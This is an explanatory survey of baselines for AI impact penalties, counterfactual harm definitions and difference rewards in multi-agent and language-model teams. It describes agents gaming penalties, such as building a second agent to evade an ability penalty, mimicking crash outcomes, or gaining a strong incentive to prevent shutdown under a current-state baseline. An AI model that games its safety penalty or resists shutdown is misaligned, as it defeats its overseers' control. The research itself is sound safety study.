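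Under the inaction baseline, Armstrong finds that an agent can avoid a penalty on gains in ability by building a second agent, but can't avoid a penalty on losses this way. For example, if the builder gives the second robot its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalized for the loss, unless the second robot would press the button on its orders. Relative reachability in its original form, which penalizes only losses, is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than attainable utility is. Under the same baseline, a second robot doesn't affect a penalty on changes to facts about the world, because the penalty is the same whichever robot makes the change.

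An obvious fix is to measure the second agent's abilities too, but the designer would then need a general way to recognize an agent. Armstrong compares the second robot to a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and a robot's program can determine its path just as firmly. Turner replied that solving the problem was "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Armstrong worked out these plans by hand for small illustrated worlds, so they show that the loophole exists but don't show how readily a trained agent would find it.

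### Larger worlds and recent uses

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is impractical outside small gridworlds, but attainable utility needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility in SafeLife, which has larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

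Researchers still use the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in a gridworld inspired by a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who fell in. The agent earns its task reward for reaching a goal square, and it should leave empty vats alone but smash one with a person inside.

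Tong and colleagues use the comparison with the noop twice. For the agent's position, they penalize only losses in its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. They then put the other person's position into the same value functions and add the signed difference to the reward, so the agent gains by leaving the person better off than the noop would. This second term is in effect a one-step difference reward calculated for the other person.

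In the simplest room with a trapped person, the agent with the penalty on losses left 99.7% of the vats whole but rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. With the signed term added, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. In a similar room with no one to rescue, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of the vats whole, against 3.8% for an agent with only the task reward. The signed term rewards rescues, which a penalty on losses can't do because a rescue is a gain.

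The agent that was rewarded for holding a vase over an edge also had a signed term without rollouts. In these rooms, the trapped person never moves and the vats change only when the agent smashes them, so the experiments couldn't show whether the agent would keep someone in danger in order to keep preventing the harm.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalizes each action a language-model agent proposes by how far several overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default. The method adjusts the weight of the penalty as failures occur.

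## When doing nothing is itself harmful

The inaction baselines work only if an idle agent does little harm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this condition fails for an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at any moment would cause a crash. Suppose the agent takes a bend too fast and spills a passenger's coffee. The coffee would also have spilled in the crash, so the agent gets no penalty for the spill under the stepwise inaction baseline.

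Using max(d, 0) doesn't penalize the agent for any harm that the crash would have done anyway. Using |d| also penalizes it for staying on the road, because an undamaged car is very different from a wreck.

Inaction rollouts extend the problem to straight stretches of road. A car with nobody steering stays on a straight road for a while, so comparing the two states directly would register the spill. Rollouts continue the comparison to the next bend. Suppose the bend is five steps ahead, γ is 0.99, and the coffee has a value of 1 in the cup and 0 on the seat. In the baseline rollout, the coffee stays in the cup for five states, so its rollout value is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. After the real spill, the value is 0. The agent is therefore penalized for a loss of 0.05, instead of the loss of 1 it would be penalized for on an endless straight road.

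The rollouts can also make an action look worse than it is. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent can jump in a rollout but can't prepare for its landing, because it takes the noop from then on. Similarly, a car that pulls out to overtake would stay in the oncoming lane until it hit something. They suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout from the actual state. The car could then finish overtaking, but the idle car in the baseline would still leave the road at the next bend.

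Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that requires a sequence of actions and becomes dangerous if the agent suddenly stops, such as carrying one end of a piano downstairs.

Starting the idle world earlier helps in some cases. If the designer switched the agent on while the car was parked, the car in the inaction baseline is still in the garage, and the penalty counts the spilled coffee in full. But Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving. The idle world then contains a crash almost from the start, and the penalty compares the rest of the journey with a wreck. With |d|, this also recreates the problem of the rescued vase. Once the agent has its reward for arriving, it can reduce its penalty by making the passengers' condition more like that of crash victims.

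For a single choice, a difference reward with the same default would still rank careful driving above spilling the coffee, provided that world utility counts the coffee. An impact measure has to work when nobody has specified that the coffee matters, and in that case whether the spill counts at all depends on the noop.

### Replacing the noop

One remedy is for an expert to write a default policy known to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default, but add that this is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing a safe policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

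An example from Vika shows how much the expert may have to build into the default. A car has accelerated along a straight road and will continue at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. Following the road is no safer than the noop, since both take the car into the pedestrian. The expert has to add a rule for red lights, and then others for ice, roadworks and ambulances, until the default is a fairly complete driving policy. The agent is not penalized for any harm the default would still cause. If the default never slows down for puddles, for instance, the agent can soak people on the pavement without penalty.

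In the comments on the post, adamShimi noted that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as the death of the pedestrian. Krakovna replied that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for effects it didn't cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. This argument is a good reason not to penalize an agent when somebody eats their sushi, but it is less convincing for the car, because the car's speed results from the agent's own earlier action.

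Turner suggested a default that needs fewer rules. The designer would train a "dumber" policy and, at each step, use its action in place of the stepwise baseline's noop. This would help encode what should normally happen, and the agent would be improving on the weak policy. Turner mentioned this only in passing and reported no experiments.

Designers still have to choose how to train the weak policy, and that choice determines which harms go unpenalized. If they train it on the task reward, which doesn't account for vases, a weak agent may walk through the vase just as a strong one would, and the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. If they train it to imitate human drivers, the agent can tailgate without penalty wherever those drivers usually did. A weak policy probably can't do anything very elaborate, but ordinary side effects don't require much skill. The policy also has to be good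 enough to keep the car on the road.

The commenter proposed comparing the results of both braking and the noop with the current state. The pedestrian is alive now, so their death would be a bigger change than the car stopping. Nobody has to specify anything, and new harms are still penalized when a danger already exists. Turner liked the idea but saw a serious drawback. A shutdown would count as a large change, as it does with the starting-state baseline, so the agent would have a strong incentive to prevent it.

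A designer could instead compare each action with the least harmful one available. On the winding road that is careful driving, so the spilled coffee counts in full. Let h(a) be the harm done by action a, and h_min the harm done by the least harmful action. The penalty is

β · [h(a) − h_min]

No action does less harm than h_min, so the bracket is never negative. The signed penalty, max(d, 0) and |d| therefore all give the same result. For a single choice, h_min is the same for every action, so the agent has the same preferences as it would under a plain penalty on harm.

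Under this default, the agent is penalized for any harm it could have avoided, including harm it had no part in. An agent that drives past a stranded motorist is penalized for not stopping. This creates the same incentive to interfere that led designers to abandon the signed penalty. The designer also has to define h beforehand. Relative reachability can't supply h, because it measures loss against a baseline that someone must already have chosen.

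### When every action looks large

A noop that leads to a crash makes the penalty for other harms too small. But in an environment where small disturbances grow, the noop can make the penalty for everything too large, because almost any action has an enormous impact compared with doing nothing. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger. The movement can eventually alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born and the later history of the world changes.

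Lindner and colleagues call the result an *inaction incentive*. The agent does nothing unless the weight on the penalty is small, but a penalty with a weight small enough to let the agent act may no longer prevent real side effects.

In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, any β between 2 and 50 worked. Now suppose that moving at all changes the later weather enough to add 100 to the deviation. The agent makes the omelette, worth 50 points, only if 101β is less than 50, so β must be below about 0.5. Both routes change the weather, so the detour around the vase still reduces the deviation by only 1, and the agent takes this 2-point detour only if β is above 2. No value of β therefore leads the agent to both make the omelette and avoid the vase.

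Even when a suitable value of β exists, it may be hard to find safely. A designer might start with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that if they lower β too much at once, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

They also distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks, from atypical ones. The penalty prevents almost all useful work if the environment is sensitive to movement, but even a large penalty barely affects the agent's normal operation if the environment is sensitive only to the firing of onboard weapons.

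The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can't foresee how its movements will affect the weather won't count those effects, but one with a powerful physics engine will. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, because it has to predict its side effects to avoid them.

Another default wouldn't solve this either, because two ordinary movements lead to different weather just as a movement and a noop do. The designer could describe the world more coarsely, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their list of variables, so that the positions of individual atoms don't count. Lindner and colleagues doubt this would work, because differences in the weather would still show up in a coarse description, and an advanced agent might change how it represents the world, leaving the designer with no control over the level of detail.

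Counting only large objects doesn't help. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument in which an AI works out that its actions have unbalanced the Earth slightly, but enough to noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with the mass displaced.

The more promising remedy, proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities. A robot that crosses the room today may change which days are wet next year, but if it doesn't change the chance of rain on any day, the deviation is zero. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 and knew of no impact penalty that had implemented it.

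It would not help if the agent could predict next year's weather exactly, because each probability would be 0 or 1 and the comparison would again be between two single histories. To avoid this, the designer would have to calculate the probabilities from less information than the agent has. The deviation measure would still have to treat a change from drizzle to sunshine differently from a hurricane.

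### Harming and failing to help

Philosophers and computer scientists defining harm must also choose a default. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This seems to compare the action with doing nothing, but Richens and colleagues let whoever asks about harm specify the default, because no single comparison suits every case.

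In one of their examples, which is similar to the earlier one about tipping, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. This harms Bob if Alice is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, but not if she has no obligation to give them to him.

Their earlier example of two treatments shows how much measured harm can depend on the default. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and get no benefit from it, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2 and die if given it. The three traits are independent. The table gives the share of patients harmed, meaning those who die but would have lived under the default.

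| Decision | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 | Default: best option for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% | 16% |

A passing bystander has no duty to treat anyone, so Richens and colleagues compare the bystander's inaction with no treatment and find no harm. They compare a doctor's inaction with treatment 1 if clinical guidelines require it, and in this model the doctor harms 30% of the patients. The last column uses the least harmful action as the default. With that default, the two treatments do equal harm, although treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment.

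Any fixed default action scores zero harm because it is compared with itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, objects to this with the example of a doctor who gives a patient the recommended drug, which causes a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but if the recommended drug is the default, there is no harm under the definition proposed by Richens and colleagues. They reply that an action is trivially no worse than itself, and that calling it the default doesn't make it harmless or morally right. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment.

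This answer is reasonable for someone investigating a death, who can ask about harm several times, using a different default each time. But an agent in training has one penalty with one default, so it is not penalized for anything the default action does.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead. An action harms a person if it causes them to fall below that level when an alternative would have caused a better outcome. They apply this definition to an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to respond to a warning, but the cars will collide in eight. The autonomous car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the collision would have.

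Steering into the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have. If the default level is that Bob is unhurt, steering still harmed him, but not "strictly", because the alternative was worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the other car if the system had warned him. If that is true and a warning counts as an available action, the harm is strict. The manufacturer had limited the system to steering into the fence or not intervening, so whether the harm is strict depends partly on who decides which actions count as available.

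A default level of wellbeing can also make failing to help count as harm. Richens and colleagues change the golf example so that a thief, Eve, will rob Bob unless he is holding a club. Alice doesn't know this and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. For the robbery to count as harm, the default level must be higher than Bob's wellbeing after it. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so under this definition Alice harmed him too. If the definition uses default actions instead, the defaults can be that Alice keeps her clubs and Eve doesn't steal, and then only Eve harms Bob.

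### Who sets the norm

People with different interests may choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose diagnostic system is more accurate than its doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human doctor had made the diagnosis, since a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under it. The two sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

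Some methods take existing practice as the norm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that give a human expert a set of likely answers. Such a system does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong when using it. The user chooses how much harm to tolerate on average. An error that the expert would have made anyway doesn't count as harm, even if a better system would have prevented it.

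In other methods, the designer ranks the actions beforehand, for instance by how aggressive a treatment is. One such method, from Li, Wu and Shi's *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalizes the probability that an action turns out worse than a reference action. In a made-up example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Choosing surgery only for the first decision gives 29 and is worse in a quarter of them. With medication as the reference, however, never operating counts as harmless, no matter how many patients surgery would have helped.

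A norm based on current practice also changes as practice changes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show what can go wrong with a hypothetical example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active disease. A hospital switches to a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse, compared with the current standard:

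- Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less severe form of drug resistance.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, so the hospital adopts them. At least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it switches again. The hospital compared each change with the default at the time, yet at least two thirds of the patients would have done better with no treatment, the original default, than with the weak antibiotics it now prescribes.

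The rule fails because it counts how many patients do better or worse, but not by how much. If the six outcomes score from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), all three options average 3.5. A designer who repeatedly replaced Turner's weak policy with the improved one could have the same problem if the penalty counted harms this way.

The developer of a conversational model may set the norm directly. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Claude under which the model should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. The guidance lists downsides of unhelpful responses, including failing to provide useful information and failing to support people who need access to important resources. Refusing to tell someone whether two medicines are safe to take together therefore has a downside under this guidance, but an impact penalty that used the refusal as its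 noop would score it as zero.

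## Taking the agent's expected behaviour as the default

A designer who doesn't want to choose a norm can use the agent's expected behaviour as the default. The aristocrat utility does this by comparing the outcome of the agent's action with the average outcome over its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. In a difference reward, this default gives the agent an especially clear learning signal. As the baseline for an impact penalty, it results in little or no penalty for whatever the agent does regularly.

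### Why the average gives a clear signal

A reward of the form G − D is factored whenever D doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so the designer can choose the D that makes learning easiest. Tumer and Wolpert measure ease of learning by *learnability*, a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the change in the agent's average reward when it switches actions. The noise is how much its reward varies because of the other agents while its own action stays the same.

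Suppose van 7 takes the ring road on half of its days and the high street on the rest. Independently of this, the other vans do well on half of all days and badly on the rest. World utility is then:

| Other vans | Van 7 on the ring road | Van 7 on the high street | Van 7 absent | Average of the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do well | 100 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Do badly | 70 | 68 | 65 | 69 |

The ring road is worth 6 points more on average (85 against 79). The signal is therefore 6 whichever default the designer uses, but the noise differs. The last column below gives the average of the two routes' reward variances.

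| Subtracted term | Reward for the ring road | Reward for the high street | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 or 70 | 90 or 68 | 173 |
| G with van 7 absent | 15 or 5 | 5 or 3 | 13 |
| G with van 7 on the high street | 10 or 2 | 0 or 0 | 8 |
| Average of G over the two routes | 5 or 1 | −5 or −1 | 4 |

To see why the average does best, let G(a, o) be world utility when the agent does a and the others do o. Let A(o) be the average of G over the agent's actions, weighted by their probabilities f(a). The reward splits into two parts:

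G(a, o) − D(o) = [A(o) − D(o)] + [G(a, o) − A(o)]

For every o, the second bracket averages to zero over the agent's actions. The cross terms therefore cancel, and the noise is

Var[A(o) − D(o)] + Σ f(a) · Var[G(a, o) − A(o)]

Only the first part depends on D, and it is zero when D equals A, give or take a constant. Subtracting A gives the aristocrat utility:

AU = G(a, o) − Σ f(b) · G(b, o)

In the example, the second part of the noise is 4. Using absence as the default adds 9, because A exceeds the subtracted term by 10 on good days and by 4 on bad ones.

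The derivation assumes that the other agents' actions don't depend on the agent's. Tumer and Wolpert say only that the result holds under "benign approximations". Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, prove that noise limits how good an agent's choices can be on average. Low noise is therefore necessary for good learning but not formally sufficient, although they report that the limit is usually tight in practice.

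### An average that changes as the agent learns

The designer needs the agent's current action probabilities to compute the aristocrat utility. But the agent changes its behaviour as it learns from this reward, so the average based on those probabilities no longer describes what it does. Wolpert and Tumer call this a self-consistency problem.

Suppose van 7 learns to take the ring road 90% of the time. The correct averages are now 99 and 69.8, and subtracting them would reduce the noise to 1.44. If the designer keeps subtracting the old averages, 95 and 69, the noise stays at 4. The reward is still factored, because the old averages don't depend on today's route. An outdated average therefore slows learning but doesn't make the agent prefer the wrong route.

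Wolpert and Tumer say that the problem can be worked around but is often easier to avoid. They clamp the agent to a fixed *average action*. If an agent has three possible moves, the average clamp sets its action to a third of each move, whereas the earlier bar simulation set it to zero. No agent could actually take this average action, but G is still defined for it.

This evaluates G at the agent's average move, whereas the aristocrat utility averages G over the moves the agent can actually make. The two are equal if G is linear in the agent's part of the state, and they should be close if G is fairly smooth. Physicists call this kind of shortcut a mean-field approximation.

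### The bar experiments

Wolpert and Tumer tested the average clamp on six new variants of the bar problem. A night attended by x players contributes x · e^(−x/c) to G, and this contribution is highest when x equals c. Each player chose among seven attendance patterns and attended between one and six of the seven nights, depending on the variant.

Three groups of players learned from difference rewards, each with a different clamp. The null clamp again set a player's attendance to zero on every night, and another clamp set it to one. The average clamp spread the player's visits evenly over the week, so a player who went out once counted as a seventh of a visitor each night. A fourth group learned from G itself.

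When players attended one night, those with the average clamp quickly reached the optimum, and those with the null clamp quickly reached a fairly good result. The average clamp did well in all six variants and always beat the null clamp. As the number of nights increased, the null clamp did slightly worse, and the performance of players who learned from G fell more steeply. The all-ones clamp did poorly when players attended only a few nights, but it matched the average clamp when they attended six.

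With the null clamp, a player who attends one night receives the difference that one visitor makes to that night. With the average clamp, the player receives roughly that difference minus the average difference one visitor would make across the week. This makes the reward positive if the player picked a better night than average, and changes that affect every night equally cancel out.

With the all-ones clamp, the same player's reward depends on the six nights they don't attend, so it contains a lot of noise from other people. For a player who attends six nights, the reward depends only on the one missed night. That player's average clamp is six sevenths of a visit each night, almost the same as all ones.

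The average clamp also worked over a wider range of experimentation than the null clamp, failing only when the players were choosing almost at random. However, a player with the average clamp needs attendance figures for all seven nights, while one with the null clamp needs them only for the nights it attended. This could matter in a system where communication is limited.

Wolpert and Tumer assumed that every player was equally likely to choose any pattern. They call this a very crude approximation, because the players were learning to prefer some patterns, but the average clamp still performed best.

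*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives some further support for this default in a different problem, where each of 100 agents chose three of four music formats. Clamping an agent to all four formats worked better than clamping it to none. The average choice is three quarters of each format, which is closer to all four than to none.

In the problem of the faulty measuring devices, choosing devices at random gives better results as the number of devices grows, simply because more errors average out. Only agents with the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice, while agents with a fixed clamp improved at about the same rate.

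### COMA and Dr.Reinforce

Later methods avoid most of the self-consistency problem by recalculating the average at every update. They use *policy gradients*, in which the agent's policy is a set of action probabilities controlled by adjustable settings. After each trial, the learning algorithm changes the settings to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The algorithm can read the probabilities directly from the policy.

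Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients, or COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, applies the aristocrat utility to long-run reward. A neural network called a critic estimates Q(s, a, o), the total future reward if the agent does a and the others do o in state s. The agent learns from

Q(s, a, o) − Σ π(b) · Q(s, b, o)

where π(b) is the current probability that the agent would choose b. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as how much the chosen action improved the joint value compared with what the agent would have done on average.

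Subtracting this average leaves the expected update unchanged. Write ∇ for the rate of change as the settings of the policy change. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(a), which equals ∇π(a)/π(a). If the subtracted term B doesn't depend on the agent's action, its average contribution is

Σ π(a) · [∇π(a)/π(a)] · B = B · ∇ Σ π(a) = B · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. Suppose van 7's only setting is p, the probability that it takes the ring road. The multiplier is 1/p for the ring road and −1/(1 − p) for the high street. Multiplying each by its probability and by B gives B and −B, which add up to 0.

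Castellini and colleagues use this argument for Dr.Reinforce, the method that adds up one-step difference rewards. As the depot example showed, it is sound for the current step but not necessarily for later ones. In the version for unknown reward functions, the agent learns from

r − Σ π(b) · R(s, b, o)

Here r is the reward the team received, and R is a neural network's prediction of the reward. Suppose the network overrates the high street by 10 points. This raises the subtracted average, but the rise is the same whichever route van 7 takes, so the error adds no bias for that step. COMA uses its critic in both terms, so the same error in the critic would make the high street look 10 points better than it is and make the van more likely to choose it.

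The reward network is also easier to train than a critic, which learns partly from its own changing estimates, because the network only has to reproduce rewards the team has received. Castellini and colleagues report that their methods can significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods for teams, particularly with more agents.

Averaging can require many more reward evaluations. *Look Back* (2026) compares several methods on a problem where each agent makes a single choice, and counts every evaluation of a real or counterfactual reward. With K agents, an episode takes 1 + K evaluations for a difference reward with one default and 1 + 20K for COMA, which is 61 and 1,201 for 60 agents. The paper's own method uses three alternatives per agent and takes 181. After 10 million evaluations, it outperformed COMA for every team size. It also outperformed ordinary difference rewards with 8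 and 20 agents, but the two were close with 60. When the total number of evaluations is limited, a clearer signal from each episode may not make up for having far fewer episodes.

The plain average is not always the best term to subtract. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) show that the term giving the least noisy update weights each result by the square of its multiplier as well as by its probability. The multiplier tends to be larger for rare actions. With two routes, this swaps the weights, so for a van that takes the ring road 90% of the time, the term to subtract is 10% of the ring-road result plus 90% of the high-street result. The plain average is best here only if the routes are equally likely.

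An unbiased update can still be unstable. On a cooperative task in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), COMA repeatedly collapsed, and the average it subtracts swung widely. The paper suggests that the task's conflict between individual and collective incentives may be responsible.

Researchers continue to adapt the average. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a separate average for each of a team's objectives by sampling actions from the agent's current policy. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also averages over the agent's policy, but unlike COMA, it doesn't hold the teammates' actions fixed.

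### Teams of language-model agents

When language models work as a team, one agent's action may be a whole message. There are too many possible messages to compute COMA's sum over all of them, so the designer can sample a few alternatives or use a different default.

The C3 method in *The Trace Is the State* samples several alternatives to a message from the same agent's policy and reruns the rest of the team after each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other sampled messages, so the default is the agent's expected behaviour. Leaving the message out of that average keeps the average independent of it.

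On a team of two, C3's ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh runs per message. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29. The team solved 82.8% of the mathematics problems in MATH500 after training with C3, compared with 74.5% after training with a method that gives every message in a run the same score.

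*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses absence as the default. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. To score the Thinker, they subtract the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. In their main comparison, this method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results elsewhere were mixed. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model scored 45% with this method and 57.5% with the shared reward.

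The Solver's absence can't serve as its default, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so Li and colleagues had to give the Solver a different kind of reward. Expected behaviour can serve as the default for any agent, since every agent has a policy to average over.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes both methods as "leave-one-out", but C3 leaves one message out of an average over messages by the same agent, while Li and colleagues leave out the agent itself.

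Ben-Gal and Tong compare the two defaults in general. In their example, two agents answer a question and a router, which selects the answer to use, picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8. A correct answer earns 1 point. Suppose also that agent 1 is right 60% of the time on this question. Its average rewards are:

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Shared reward | Default: agent 1 absent | Default: agent 1's expected answer |
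|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.48 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

Under every reward, agent 1 gets 0.8 more for being right than for being wrong, whatever agent 2 does. But when the default is absence, the size of agent 1's reward still depends on whether agent 2 was right. Using expected behaviour as the default removes that dependence.

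Using absence as the default can still work well in practice. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiment with nine agents, a reward based on removing the agent led to faster learning than a shared reward and allowed twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference between the rewards during training.

*The Trace Is the State* measures how far apart the defaults can be, using 150 problems and a team of three agents. In the 52 cases where the first agent's message had the most influence and the alternatives differed in value, the two subtracted terms differed by an average of 0.20, where the final reward is at most 1. Some differences were positive and others negative, and they nearly cancelled overall. At any one point, the difference affects all of an agent's possible messages equally, so it can't change which message ranks highest, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

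The same experiment compared an absent agent with an idle one. Results did not detectably differ between deleting the agent's message and replacing it with a placeholder that contributed nothing. This is reassuring for short chains of models solving mathematics problems, but those chains don't include people who have organized their work around the agent, as the staff of a hospital ward might.

If a message barely affects the outcome, no choice of default can make its credit informative. With the same number of samples at each point, C3 ranked alternative opening messages consistently in a team of two (agreement of 0.64) but hardly at all consistently in a chain of ten (0.01). The noise roughly doubled in the longer chain, but the bigger change was that the differences between messages almost vanished, because the first agent only restated the problem.

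Some methods still use a fixed action as the default. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) introduces CREDIT, which replays a team's whole policy with and without a query for information, so its default is close to a noop. Recent work on language models therefore uses all three kinds of default from the older literature.

### The agent's own average as an impact baseline

Now suppose the designer uses expected behaviour as the baseline for an impact penalty. An agent breaks a vase with probability p, and the harm is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The average harm under its own policy is p, so the deviation |d| is 1 − p when it breaks the vase and p when it doesn't. The expected penalty, before multiplying by β, is

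p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · p = 2p(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.5 for an agent that breaks the vase half the time, 0.18 for one that breaks it 90% of the time, and zero for one that always breaks it. It is also zero for an agent that never breaks the vase, so the measure penalizes inconsistency, and the most careful agent gets the same penalty as the most destructive one.

Raising β doesn't help. If walking through the vase saves 2 points, an agent that always does so keeps both points at any β.

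The result of training depends on how often the agent initially breaks the vase. Suppose β is 10 and the learning algorithm treats the average as fixed during each update, as COMA does. The penalty is 10(1 − p) for breaking the vase and 10p for sparing it, so breaking is worthwhile if 2 is greater than 10(1 − 2p), or when p is above 0.4. An agent that starts by breaking the vase 30% of the time learns to stop, while one that starts at 50% learns to break it every time. With max(d, 0), sparing the vase carries no penalty and the threshold rises to 0.8, but an agent that starts above it still learns to break the vase.

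The bend in the penalty causes this, as it did with other defaults. With the signed difference, the penalty for breaking the vase is always β higher than the penalty for sparing it, so the same training would teach any agent with β above 2 to spare the vase. But this works only because each update compares single actions. If the designer scored a whole policy against its own average, the signed penalty would be zero for every p.

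An agent's aristocrat utility likewise always averages zero over its own actions. This is not a problem for a difference reward, which only has to rank single actions, but an impact penalty must be able to discourage a habit that the task reward allows. In the winding road example, using the agent's average behaviour as the baseline would at least keep the baseline car from crashing, but an agent that spilled coffee at every bend would receive no penalty for it.

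### What people expected

The designer can avoid this by taking the expectation from someone else. Let q be the probability that people gave to the agent breaking the vase, fixed before the agent acts. With |d|, breaking the vase now costs 1 − q and sparing it costs q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If people thought there was a 2% chance of a breakage, the results are:

| Probability that the agent breaks the vase | Penalty against its own average | Penalty against people's expectation |
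|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

A version of this idea came up in a forum discussion of a Future of Life Institute (2020) podcast episode about AI alignment research. One commenter argued that the stepwise inaction baseline was the natural way to measure an agent's impact on a person. Another preferred to use "what the human expected the agent to do" as the baseline. The two baselines usually give the same result. For example, people don't expect a stranger to step on their foot or steal their wallet, so doing either counts as an impact under both.

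The two baselines measure impact differently in traffic. If the stepwise baseline replaces other drivers' last actions with nothing, every driver who stays awake has a huge impact on everyone nearby. The second baseline uses expected behaviour as the default, and people expect drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who passes out and causes an accident has a large one.

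The first commenter answered that the ordinary inaction baseline avoids this, because the other drivers would never have left their garages. The second commenter objected that a person, unlike an agent in a training episode, has no obvious starting point. The commenter also objected that the roads would always be empty in that baseline, so people would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

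The first commenter also pointed out that an expectation is a counterfactual, because someone has to model what would have happened if things had gone as expected. This requires a lot of subjective information that may be hard to collect. The expectation may not even be well defined, since a person can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and still feel that they should have expected it.

The second commenter accepted this and saw no clear way to turn the proposal into code. The proposal was meant to predict what people would *call* impactful, and the commenter had no strong opinion on which baseline would best prevent catastrophes. More broadly, the commenter argued that all baselines are counterfactuals and counterfactuals are hard, so there may be no natural baseline.

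Used as a penalty, the proposal would improve on the inaction baseline by distinguishing the rescued vase from the open front door. People who send an agent to rescue a vase expect the vase to be whole afterwards, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. They also expect an agent that goes to the shop to shut the door, so leaving it open is a deviation. A user who asks a language model to submit a form expects the form to arrive, so the model would not be penalised for submitting it, whereas a noop baseline counts the submission as an impact. A false murder tip would count as an impact under both baselines.

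But people can expect harm. If everyone knows that a cleaning robot breaks things and puts q at 0.9, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.1. With |d|, the penalty for sparing it is 0.9, so the robot does better to break it. Using max(d, 0) removes the penalty for sparing the vase, but the penalty for breaking it is still only 0.1.

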